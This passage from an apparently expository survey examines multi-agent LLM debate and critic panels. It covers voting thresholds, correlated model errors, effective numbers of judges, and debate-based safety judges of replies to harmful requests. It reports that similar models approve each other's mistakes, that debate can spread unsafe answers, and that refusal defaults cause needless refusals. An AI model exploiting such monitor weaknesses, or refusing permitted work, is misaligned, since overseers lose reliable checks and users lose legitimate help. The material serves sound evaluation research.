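They also compared the measures with human judgments of debates on two subjects. For city planning, they based the agents on interviews with people from public agencies, private industry, academia and non-governmental organisations in Miami. For politics, the agents played US senators. Each subject had 60 pairs of debates, and three annotators read each pair and chose the debate with better deliberation. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice 51 to 57 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A judge model's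 overall score predicted it 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and the average of the four measures did so 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Some of this success comes from the instructions, which told annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, nearly the same qualities the measures describe.

Pitre and colleagues used 100 MMLU-Pro questions, which have right answers, and looked at debates where most agents were wrong at first. Debates with high engagement scores reached the right answer 74 per cent of the time, and those with low scores 40 per cent. However, a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers. Those changes raise the engagement score by definition, so the result doesn't show that more engaged debate causes better answers.

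Mixing models in the politics debates raised balance from 0.12 to 0.20 but lowered the agents' satisfaction with the outcome. Groups running on one model agreed more easily, and a designer who measured only satisfaction could be misled into preferring them.

The measures also treat changing position as a sign of good participation. An agent that gives in to the majority can raise the responsiveness score by moving closer to the others, while an agent with a sound objection may have good reason to keep its position. If the tenants' agent in the example kept its view at 2 throughout, its contribution to engagement would be zero, even if only the cap allowed the tenants to stay in their homes.

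## Combining the verdicts of several critics

Keeping critics apart preserves their objections, but the designer must then combine several verdicts into one decision. If two of five critics object, for example, the designer needs a rule for whether the answer goes back for revision.

### One author, several critics

An early system of this kind comes from Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *N-CRITICS*. One main model does the writing, and the procedure is a loop:

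1. The main model answers the question.
2. Several other models criticise the answer, and so does the main model.
3. If the critiques indicate that the answer is good enough, the loop stops.
4. If not, a program adds the critiques to the prompt and the main model answers again. The loop runs at most four times.

In one published example, the question was what Eva Herzigová advertised with the slogan "hello boys". The main model answered with Herzigová's name. One critic pointed out that the answer should be a product. Another went beyond finding a fault and gave the correct answer, the Wonderbra, which the main model adopted.

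Mousavi and colleagues tested factual accuracy on 400 questions from each of three datasets. Llama-70B wrote the answers, and Llama-70B and WizardLM-70B criticised them. The share of exactly right answers rose from 73.2 to 78.0 per cent on TriviaQA, from 48.8 to 50.9 on AmbigNQ and from 41.8 to 43.1 on HotpotQA. Only the first gain, about 19 questions, is large enough to mean much. Revision stopped when the answer no longer changed, so these results, unlike some early ones on self-correction, didn't depend on an answer key. But they don't include a comparison with majority voting. Critics with 13 billion parameters failed to improve the answers and sometimes made them worse.

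The other task was to continue 1,700 harmless prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. Three chatbots and Perspective API, a service that rates text for toxicity, assessed the continuations. Average toxicity for the model Wizard-13B fell from 0.213 to 0.068. But the loop stopped once measured toxicity was below 10 per cent, and the paper seems to use the same measurement to score the final text, so the stopping rule itself would account for some of the improvement. Adding critics stopped helping after four. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the main model had reached its limit, but critics that repeat one another would produce the same plateau.

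### How many objections to require

Suppose five critics judge independently. Each notices a real fault half the time and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound answers. If a critic objects with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of *n* critics object is:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *pʲ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* critics from *n*. The table applies this formula to faulty answers (*p* = 0.5) and sound ones (*p* = 0.1). The last column assumes that one answer in five is faulty.

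| Objections required | Faulty answers caught (%) | Sound answers rejected (%) | Share of rejected answers that are faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 | 41.0 | 37 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 8.1 | 71 |
| 3 (majority) | 50.0 | 0.9 | 94 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 0.05 | 99 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.001 | over 99 |

A majority of the five catches no more faults than one critic alone, though it almost never rejects a sound answer. When each critic notices a subtler fault only 40 per cent of the time, the majority catches just 32 per cent of such faults, while acting on any single objection still catches 92 per cent. Majority rule therefore suits faults that most critics notice.

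The best rule also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Out of 100 answers, requiring two objections instead of one prevents the rejection of about 26 sound answers but lets through about three more faulty ones. Rejecting an answer on a single objection is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty answer is more harmful than rejecting about eight sound ones.

Real checkers can behave much like the invented critics. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests systems that verify citations. Those that searched several databases and flagged a citation if any search found no match caught 97 to 99 per cent of bad citations, but also flagged 43 to 48 per cent of good ones. A more conservative program caught 82 per cent of bad citations and flagged 5 per cent of good ones. Changing only the flagging rule, with the same databases and matching method, altered the false alarm rate about fifteenfold.

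A designer can also start by limiting the share of sound answers the system may reject. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares rules under limits of 0, 5 and 10 per cent, and a rule that exceeds the limit gets no credit for catching errors. The rules include rejecting a solution if any of 16 judgments is negative, and rejecting it only if all 16 are. Under the zero limit, a single judgment from the open model gpt-oss-120b earned no credit on any of three test sets. Under the 10 per cent limit, it was credited with catching 54.4 per cent of wrong solutions on one set, 43.3 per cent on another and none on the third.

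If one objection is enough to reject an answer, a single broken critic can block every answer. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check whether an agent has completed a task. Between 87.9 and 96.0 per cent of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. In one batch, about a third of the programs did this. If each of five critics independently had a one-in-three chance of having this fault, 87 per cent of panels would reject everything. Testing each critic on a few answers known to be correct would reveal the fault.

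Other critics approve too easily. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for mathematical proofs in which verifiers running on different models review each attempt. In three of twelve cases, a verifier running on Google's Gemini approved a supposed solution to an open problem, but one running on OpenAI's GPT rejected it. A system that relied on the Gemini verifier alone would have announced a solution three times. Requiring one more approval was enough to prevent this, provided the second verifier didn't make the same mistake.

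Counting verdicts also ignores the reasons behind them. In *RTLC* (2026), a model judges several times which of two replies is better, then reads all its verdicts and writes a final one. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 items and was right on 18 of them, for a net gain of 12. A good argument from one sample can therefore outweigh several bad ones, although the model weighing the arguments has the same tendencies as the one that wrote them.

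### What shared mistakes do to a panel

Critics that tend to miss the same faults are worth less than their number suggests. Suppose the error in each verdict has variance σ² and the errors of any two critics have correlation *r*. The average of *n* verdicts then has this variance:

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

An average of *m* independent verdicts has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of critics:

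*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.6, five critics are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding critics barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation | 3 critics | 5 critics | 9 critics | 32 critics | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

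The limit of 1.5 people for a single casino visitor's guesses follows from the same formula, with a correlation of about two thirds.

The formula describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't directly give the error rates of a rule. To calculate those, suppose that all five critics repeat one critic's verdict in 60 per cent of cases and judge independently in the other 40 per cent. The correlation between any two critics is then 0.6, and the earlier figures change as follows.

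| Objections required | Faults caught, independent (%) | Faults caught, correlated (%) | Sound answers rejected, independent (%) | Sound answers rejected, correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 62.5 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| 3 (majority) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

Acting on any objection now misses almost a third of the faults, and majority rule rejects about seven times as many sound answers as before. The choice of rule matters less because most of the time the critics all give the same verdict, as if there were only one. Other patterns of correlation with the same average would give different numbers.

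The correlation has to be between errors, because critics also agree when they are all right. Five perfect critics would reject every faulty answer and accept every sound one, so their verdicts would correlate perfectly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the formula to repeated judgments by one model, avoids this problem by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. Two reasoning models seemed to repeat themselves much more than the others when the two groups were pooled, but the difference disappeared when they were separated.

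### How alike the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

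Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. In the jacket problem, even models with nothing in common would tend to answer €80. But a shared mistake affects a majority vote in the same way whether it comes from the agents' training or from a misleading question.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and a shared architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, their regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from different companies may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company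 Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score called CAPA. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

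Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement assumes that the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models.

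Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with accuracy across 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. In a preliminary search for the cause, they found that harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to weaken it much.

Similarity also affected how models graded one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine graders, models similar to the grader received higher marks even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A critic that shares the misconceptions of the model it reviews will tend to approve them.

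Critics can also adopt a mistake from the answer they are reviewing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines errors on puzzles in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. In 89 to 100 per cent of wrongful approvals, the judge accepted the proposed rule and reran the examples supplied with it, but did not check the rule against a new grid. Critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. Several critics that read the same persuasive but faulty solution could easily make the same error, even if their models had little in common.

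These correlations greatly reduce the value of large panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI they chose the more likely of two explanations, and for RewardBench the better of two replies. In every test except RewardBench, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

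| Test | Best model (%) | Vote of nine (%) | Predicted vote if independent (%) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate models and estimating each model's typical errors. Apart from one unstable method, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual vote and the predicted one.

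Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which people disagree. But even on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. The comparison with the best model understates the panel's usefulness a little, because a designer without an answer key doesn't know which model is best.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on the first three tests and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. If the aim is instead to estimate how opinion divides among people, the 32 models are worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

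Voting can discard correct answers that some of the models give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

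### Sampling, prompts and different models

A designer can try to make critics differ by sampling one model repeatedly, giving each critic its own prompt, or using different models. Sampling is the simplest method, but it leaves the model's biases unchanged.

*SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The errors of two combinations had an average correlation of 0.53 when their models came from the same family and 0.34 when they came from different families. By the formula, five critics from one family would be worth 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families would be worth 2.1. The paper concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. All 21 combinations together were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panel did not do on most tests.

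Kohli found a much smaller advantage from using different model families on MNLI, with correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random, and it fell to 1.94 when the models were asked to reason step by step. However, Kohli applied each change to all nine models at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every critic gets a different prompt. Kohli also didn't test personas.

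Li, Yu and Li come closer to that test. They replaced one model's answers at a time with those it gave when the options were reordered. The model changed some of its answers, but in 86 of 91 cases the new answers were still more closely tied to the other models' errors than they would have been if the changes were independent. In 37 cases the tie became stronger. Reordering the options is a much smaller change than assigning a new role, but the result shows that critics can give different answers without becoming more independent.

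Using different models can lower accuracy if some are weaker. Suppose a model that is right 80 per cent of the time votes with two others, and all three err independently. If the others are right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 82.6 per cent of the time. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 74.4 per cent, below that of the strong model alone. Adding weaker models is even harder to justify when the models' errors are correlated.

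This trade-off also appears when a model combines the answers instead of counting them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a layered mixture of open models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, against 57.5 for GPT-4o. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They gave a combining model either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the best of them. The combining model scored 59.1 per cent with the mixed answers and 65.7 with those from the best model. Alone, the six models scored between 25.4 and 53.1 per cent, so mixing them brought in much weaker answers.

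In further experiments on MMLU, mathematics and code, Li, Lin and colleagues found that better answers and more varied answers both improved the result, but quality had the stronger effect on all three. Mixing models helped most when they were about equally good. Adding an equally accurate Llama model to 30 combined answers from Qwen2-7B raised accuracy on MMLU by around 2 points, while adding a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Even mixing equally accurate models didn't always help, as six answers from that Llama model scored 71.3 per cent, while three from Llama and three from Qwen2-7B scored 70.7.

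Li, Yu and Li found that panels of five or seven models can improve when lower-ranked models replace some of the strongest. Swapping at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased a measure of the panel's variety. The removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. Most of the strong models remained, so they could still outvote a replacement's mistakes, and the removed models had largely duplicated the others. The search compared thousands of panels on the same items, so luck may explain part of these small gains. A designer would need to test the chosen panel on separate questions with known answers to check that it is better.

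### Whether the critique leads to a better answer

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful critique. A critic can reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason and lead the author to change something that was right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, asked people to assess critiques from an existing test that scores only the verdict. In 26 per cent of all cases, the verdict was correct but the critique was poor. These cases made up nearly a third of the critiques that the test counted as good.

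Tang and colleagues therefore ask the critic to criticise a solution and then correct it, and they score the critique by the corrected solution. Their test contains 2,093 solutions to problems in mathematics and science. About half are correct, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50 per cent. The table compares the critic's scores with the same model's scores when it solves the problems from scratch and when it criticises its own solutions. The scores are averages over eight sets of problems.

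| Model | Solves alone (%) | After self-critique (%) | Corrects others' solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Every model improved on the solutions it received from others. But four of the six would have scored higher by solving the problems from scratch, although for Llama the difference was tiny. On these problems, a critic that could find the answer was often more useful writing its own solution.

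Tang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only model that gained from criticising its own work. Most of that gain comes from two sets of problems on which its first answers were unusually poor. It scored 68.1 per cent on ARC-Challenge, where the other models scored at least 86.7, and 20.1 per cent on college mathematics, where they scored at least 40.1. On the other six sets, self-critique lowered its score by 2.9 points on average. The critiques may have fixed badly presented answers as well as faulty reasoning.

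Most of the harm occurred on specialised science questions. Self-critique lowered o1-mini's score by 28.0 points on MMLU's science and engineering subjects, and Qwen2.5-Math's by 35.6. When models criticised others' solutions, they corrected many more mistakes than in self-critique, but in these subjects they also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Further rounds of critique steadily reduced the benefit for three of the six models, while o1-mini kept its gains. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at preserving right answers.

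In *RealCritic*, the critic writes the correction, whereas in *N-CRITICS* the model that wrote the answer receives critiques from others and has to decide which to follow. *RealCritic* therefore doesn't test how well a model handles five contradictory critiques. But its results show why the number of objections required for a revision matters so much, since a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

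Return to the five independent critics, with one answer in five faulty. Suppose a revision repairs 30 per cent of the faulty answers that the panel sends back. The change in accuracy after one revision is the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled:

0.2 × faults caught × 0.3 − 0.8 × sound answers rejected × chance of spoiling one

| Objections required | Change if revision spoils 10% of sound answers (points) | Change if it spoils 30% (points) |
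|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| 2 | +4.2 | +2.9 |
| 3 (majority) | +2.9 | +2.8 |

Requiring two objections before acting gives the best result in both cases. Acting on any single objection catches the most faults, but if the author is bad at resisting mistaken criticism, the answers end up less accurate than with no critics.

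## Many-voiced judgments about safety and morals

Researchers have used debate to judge whether an existing text is harmful, to make a model's own answers safer, and to settle moral dilemmas. These tasks differ in how easily researchers can tell whether the debate helped. They can check verdicts on existing texts against human labels. To test whether debate makes answers safer, they need a reliable way to assess every answer. A moral dilemma may have no agreed answer to compare with.

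### A critic, a defender and a judge

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a system that judges replies to harmful requests. The system has to decide whether the reply would help someone do harm, since the request is harmful in every case. A large model can do this fairly well, but using one on many thousands of replies is expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore gave a small model several roles:

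1. The system scores very short replies and clear refusals as safe without a debate.
2. It removes meaningless text from the other replies and selects the five aspects of safety most relevant to the case. All agents discuss the same five.
3. A critic points out possible violations and proposes a risk level. A defender challenges the critic, for example by offering a more innocent interpretation, and proposes its own level.
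4. The two continue for up to three rounds. They stop early if they agree on the risk level or if a new message largely repeats an earlier one.
5. A judge reads the exchange and scores the reply from 1 to 10. A program turns the score into a verdict of harmful or harmless.

A score of 1 or 2 means the reply is a refusal or irrelevant, and a 3 or 4 means it contains little of use to someone planning harm. Scores of 5 and 6 are for uncertain cases. A 7 or 8 means the reply is clearly unsafe but lacks full practical detail, and a 9 or 10 means it gives direct and detailed help.

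The test set contains 11,100 replies, which people scored on the same scale. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. JailJudge is an earlier system that combines several judges, partly by voting. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are small models trained to detect harmful text.

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
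|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 0.759 | $9.03 |
| Debate, Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Debate, Qwen3-4B | 0.644 | $2.67 |
| JailJudge, Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $4.30 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.351 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | −0.006 | $0.12 |

The debate agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, at 46 per cent of the cost, based on prices from July and August 2025. However, the labels may slightly favour GPT-4o. One person scored each reply, and two more reviewed it if the scores from that person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but a human mistake was more likely to go uncorrected if GPT-4o had made the same one.

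The number of rounds affected agreement as follows.

| Rounds | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after three rounds to noise and accumulated errors, but the decline is small and they give no margins of error. Removing the shared list of five aspects from the three-round debate lowered kappa only to 0.724, so the exchange itself seems to matter more than the list.

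This is better evidence for debate than most of the results on mathematics and factual questions. But with the compute used for a three-round debate, Qwen3-14B could have judged each reply three times without debating, and Lin and colleagues don't report how well a vote among those judgments would have done. JailJudge uses voting and takes about the same amount of compute, but it differs from their system in too many other ways to show whether debate works better than voting.

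### Strict and lenient debaters

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aetheria*, use a similar pair of opponents to judge requests to AI systems that may contain text, images or both. A strict debater assumes the worst interpretation, and a lenient one looks for an innocent purpose, such as education or news reporting. Before they start, one agent turns images into text, and another finds similar past cases. After two rounds, an arbiter applies three rules in order:

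1. If the lenient debater has shown that the context is harmless, the request is safe.
2. Otherwise, if the strict debater has identified a concrete violation, the request is unsafe.
3. If neither has made its case, the request is safe.

He and colleagues tested the system on requests whose risks are hard to spot. They report precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful requests that the system flags. Of the requests that combined text and an image, 43 per cent were harmful. The table shows the results for these requests as errors per 1,000 requests.

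| Version | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83 | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| No lenient debater | 77 | 90 | 43 | 116 |
| No strict debater | 86 | 80 | 86 | 56 |
| Arbiter alone | 57 | 88 | 52 | 287 |

Removing the lenient debater made the system miss less harm and flag more harmless requests, while removing the strict one had the opposite effect. Removing the strict debater barely changed the total number of errors, so that debater mainly affected which kind of error the system made. The debate as a whole also reduced the total, since the arbiter alone made more than twice as many errors.

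The debaters didn't always have the effect that their roles suggest. On image-only requests, removing the lenient debater cut recall from 85 to 65 per cent, even though its role was to argue that the images were harmless. In the full system, GPT-4o-mini plays the debaters and GPT-4o the arbiter. When GPT-4o played every role, recall on images fell to 62 per cent. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o was too charitable in the strict role.

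Part of Aetheria's advantage over other systems comes from its access to a library drawn from 3,000 labelled cases from the same sources as the test. Most of the open models in the comparison had four examples. Without the library, Aetheria's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on requests with text and an image fell from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the best competitor's 0.75.

### What happens to unclear cases

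Aetheria's third rule is a default verdict for every case that the debate leaves open. He and colleagues chose "safe" to avoid suppressing too much harmless content. They don't test the opposite default, but an invented example shows what it would change.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It decides 850 of them, wrongly allowing 10 harmful requests and wrongly refusing 20 harmless ones. It leaves the other 150 undecided, and 30 of those are harmful.

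| Treatment of unclear requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Requests a person must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer them | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuse them | 10 | 140 | 0 |
| Send them to a person | 10 | 20 | 150 |

The agents and their arguments are the same in all three rows. Changing the default from "safe" to "unsafe" prevents 30 harmful answers but causes 120 needless refusals.

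Let *q* be the share of unclear requests that are harmful, and suppose that answering a harmful request is *c* times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Refusing the unclear requests is then the better default if *qc* > 1 − *q*, or:

*q* > 1/(1 + *c*)

In the example, *q* is 0.2, so refusal is better only if a harmful answer is more than four times as bad as a needless refusal. A service for children and an archive for historians could reasonably choose different defaults.

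The default also affects what each debater must do to win. If unclear requests count as safe, the lenient debater only has to create doubt, while the strict one has to prove a violation. More rounds then give the lenient debater more chances to raise a doubt. The results from He and colleagues offer weak support for this. Recall fell from 88.2 per cent after one round to 87.4 after two and 86.6 after three, which means the system let through about nine more harmful requests after three rounds than after one. This does not fit their suggestion that too much scrutiny may have led to excessive refusal.

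### Four ways of reading a post

*MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) detects sarcasm, hateful memes and misinformation in posts with text and images. It assigns agents different ways of reading a post instead of opposing sides. One agent looks at the explicit content, one at hidden meanings, one at contradictions between text and image, and one at the social and cultural context. A judge scores their answers, another agent points out errors, and the two agents with the best scores revise. The system keeps the revisions only if they raise the judge's scores by at least 0.1 on average. In the next round, the agents read only the best answer from the previous round. After at most three rounds, a final agent summarises the debate and gives a verdict.

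Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right 77.1 per cent of the time, averaged over three tests of 500 posts each. With four copies of it as the analysts, the average rose to 82.9 per cent. A team of different closed models reached 84.9 per cent. Even in the setup with four Claude analysts, other models act as critic and summariser, so the gain doesn't come from the four analyst roles alone.

Results depended heavily on which earlier answers the agents saw. On the sarcasm test, a team running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 82.1 per cent when agents saw only the best previous answer and 70.1 per cent when they saw all of them. The model scored 75.4 per cent alone, so debate lowered its score when agents saw every previous answer.

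Accuracy can improve even when a system misses more harmful content. On hateful memes, the best team's accuracy was 80.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 for GPT-4o alone, but its F1 score was slightly lower, at 70.9 against 71.5. The F1 score equals 2*h*/(2*h* + *e*), where *h* is the number of hateful memes caught and *e* is the total number of errors. Over 500 memes, the scores imply that the team made 28 fewer errors than GPT-4o but caught only about 117 hateful memes, compared with about 156 for GPT-4o.

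This calculation assumes that F1 refers to the harmful posts and that both systems judged all 500. Under the same assumptions, the misinformation results contradict each other. GPT-4o's scores imply that it correctly flagged 208 misleading posts, but the team's scores imply that the sample contained at most 199. Some of the published figures may be wrong, or the systems may not have been scored on the same posts. A designer who cares about missed harm should ask for the number of each kind of error.

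### Making a model's own answers safer

A debate can give the model that wrote an unsafe answer a chance to change it, whereas a judge can only accept or reject existing text. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) took this approach. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of it on two groups of three small open models. The first group was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

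In the plain version, the agents give their first answers and then debate for two exchanges. Another version adds a "devil" that attacks each answer and an "angel" that supports it, whether or not the answer is safe. A third adds a questioner that asks the agents for evidence, examples and clarification. Asad and colleagues compared these debates with single answers, with agents that revised alone, and with agents that criticised themselves using written principles, as in *Constitutional AI*.

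The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful help, and CoSafe contains conversations in which the harmful request is less direct.

| Method | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Revision alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
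| Plain debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Self-critique with principles | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Questioner and written memory | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Debate with a questioner reduced unsafe answers on HarmBench by 17.7 percentage points in the first group and 15.5 in the second. The rates for debate include first-round answers, given before any exchange, so the final answers may be safer than the table shows. The questioner ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the correction relied on outside help. Asad and colleagues report that using a weaker open model as the questioner also led to consistent improvements.

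On HarmBench, a single agent with written principles did better than any debate without memory. The principles specify what kind of fault to look for, and a debate among small models may not expose such faults. On CoSafe, however, self-critique with principles left more unsafe answers than giving a single answer did.

The last row of the table shows results for debate with a memory. Whenever a debate produces an unsafe answer, another model writes a short lesson, and the agents receive the most relevant lessons in later debates. On HarmBench, this brought debate roughly level with self-critique. Much of the improvement there seems to come from telling models what is unsafe, whether people wrote the guidance or a model derived it from earlier failures. On CoSafe, debate with memory had a clear lead.

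Asad and colleagues argue that the benefit of debate comes from more than extra computing. In one comparison, each model in the second group wrote five independent answers to each HarmBench request. On average, 42.7 per cent of the answers were unsafe, much the same as for a single answer. All five were unsafe for 29.7 per cent of requests, so a system that always picked a safe answer when one existed would do nearly as well as debate with a questioner, which had an unsafe rate of 28.9 per cent. That system would need a reliable safety checker, but the experiment already relies on one to measure the results. Self-critique did worse than debate even when allowed about as many tokens, but at least part of that comparison used debaters with memory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion.

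A low rate of unsafe answers doesn't by itself show that a method is useful, because an agent that refuses every request never gives an unsafe answer. The version with the lowest rates on HarmBench, 3.6 and 0.2 per cent, works largely as a filter, because a program blocks requests that resemble earlier failures before the agents see them. Asad and colleagues tested agents with memory on harmless questions and report few refusals and little change in accuracy.

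All these rates also depend on Llama Guard's verdicts. Asad and colleagues compared those verdicts with human ones on a sample of debate answers and found them reliable, but in Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 agreed with people no better than chance. Both findings may be right, since the two groups used different material, but a safety checker that works on one set of answers may not work on another.

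Debate can also spread harmful answers, since agents that first answered safely sometimes answer unsafely after reading what others wrote. Ending the debate once every agent has answered safely would limit this risk. It would also have saved about 46 per cent of the model calls on HarmBench, but the error rate in that test rose from 16.0 to 17.8 per cent, with fewer failures in the memory to learn from.

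Most of these results come from small models. Asad and colleagues also ran debates among Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the strongest models of 2025. These models' answers were safer than the small models' from the start and became safer over the rounds.

### Moral dilemmas in groups

A debate about a moral dilemma can change the agents' verdict without making it better or worse by any agreed standard. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) examines which way such verdicts shift. A utilitarian judgment favours the action with the best overall consequences, even if it breaks a moral rule, as when pushing one person to their death would save five others.

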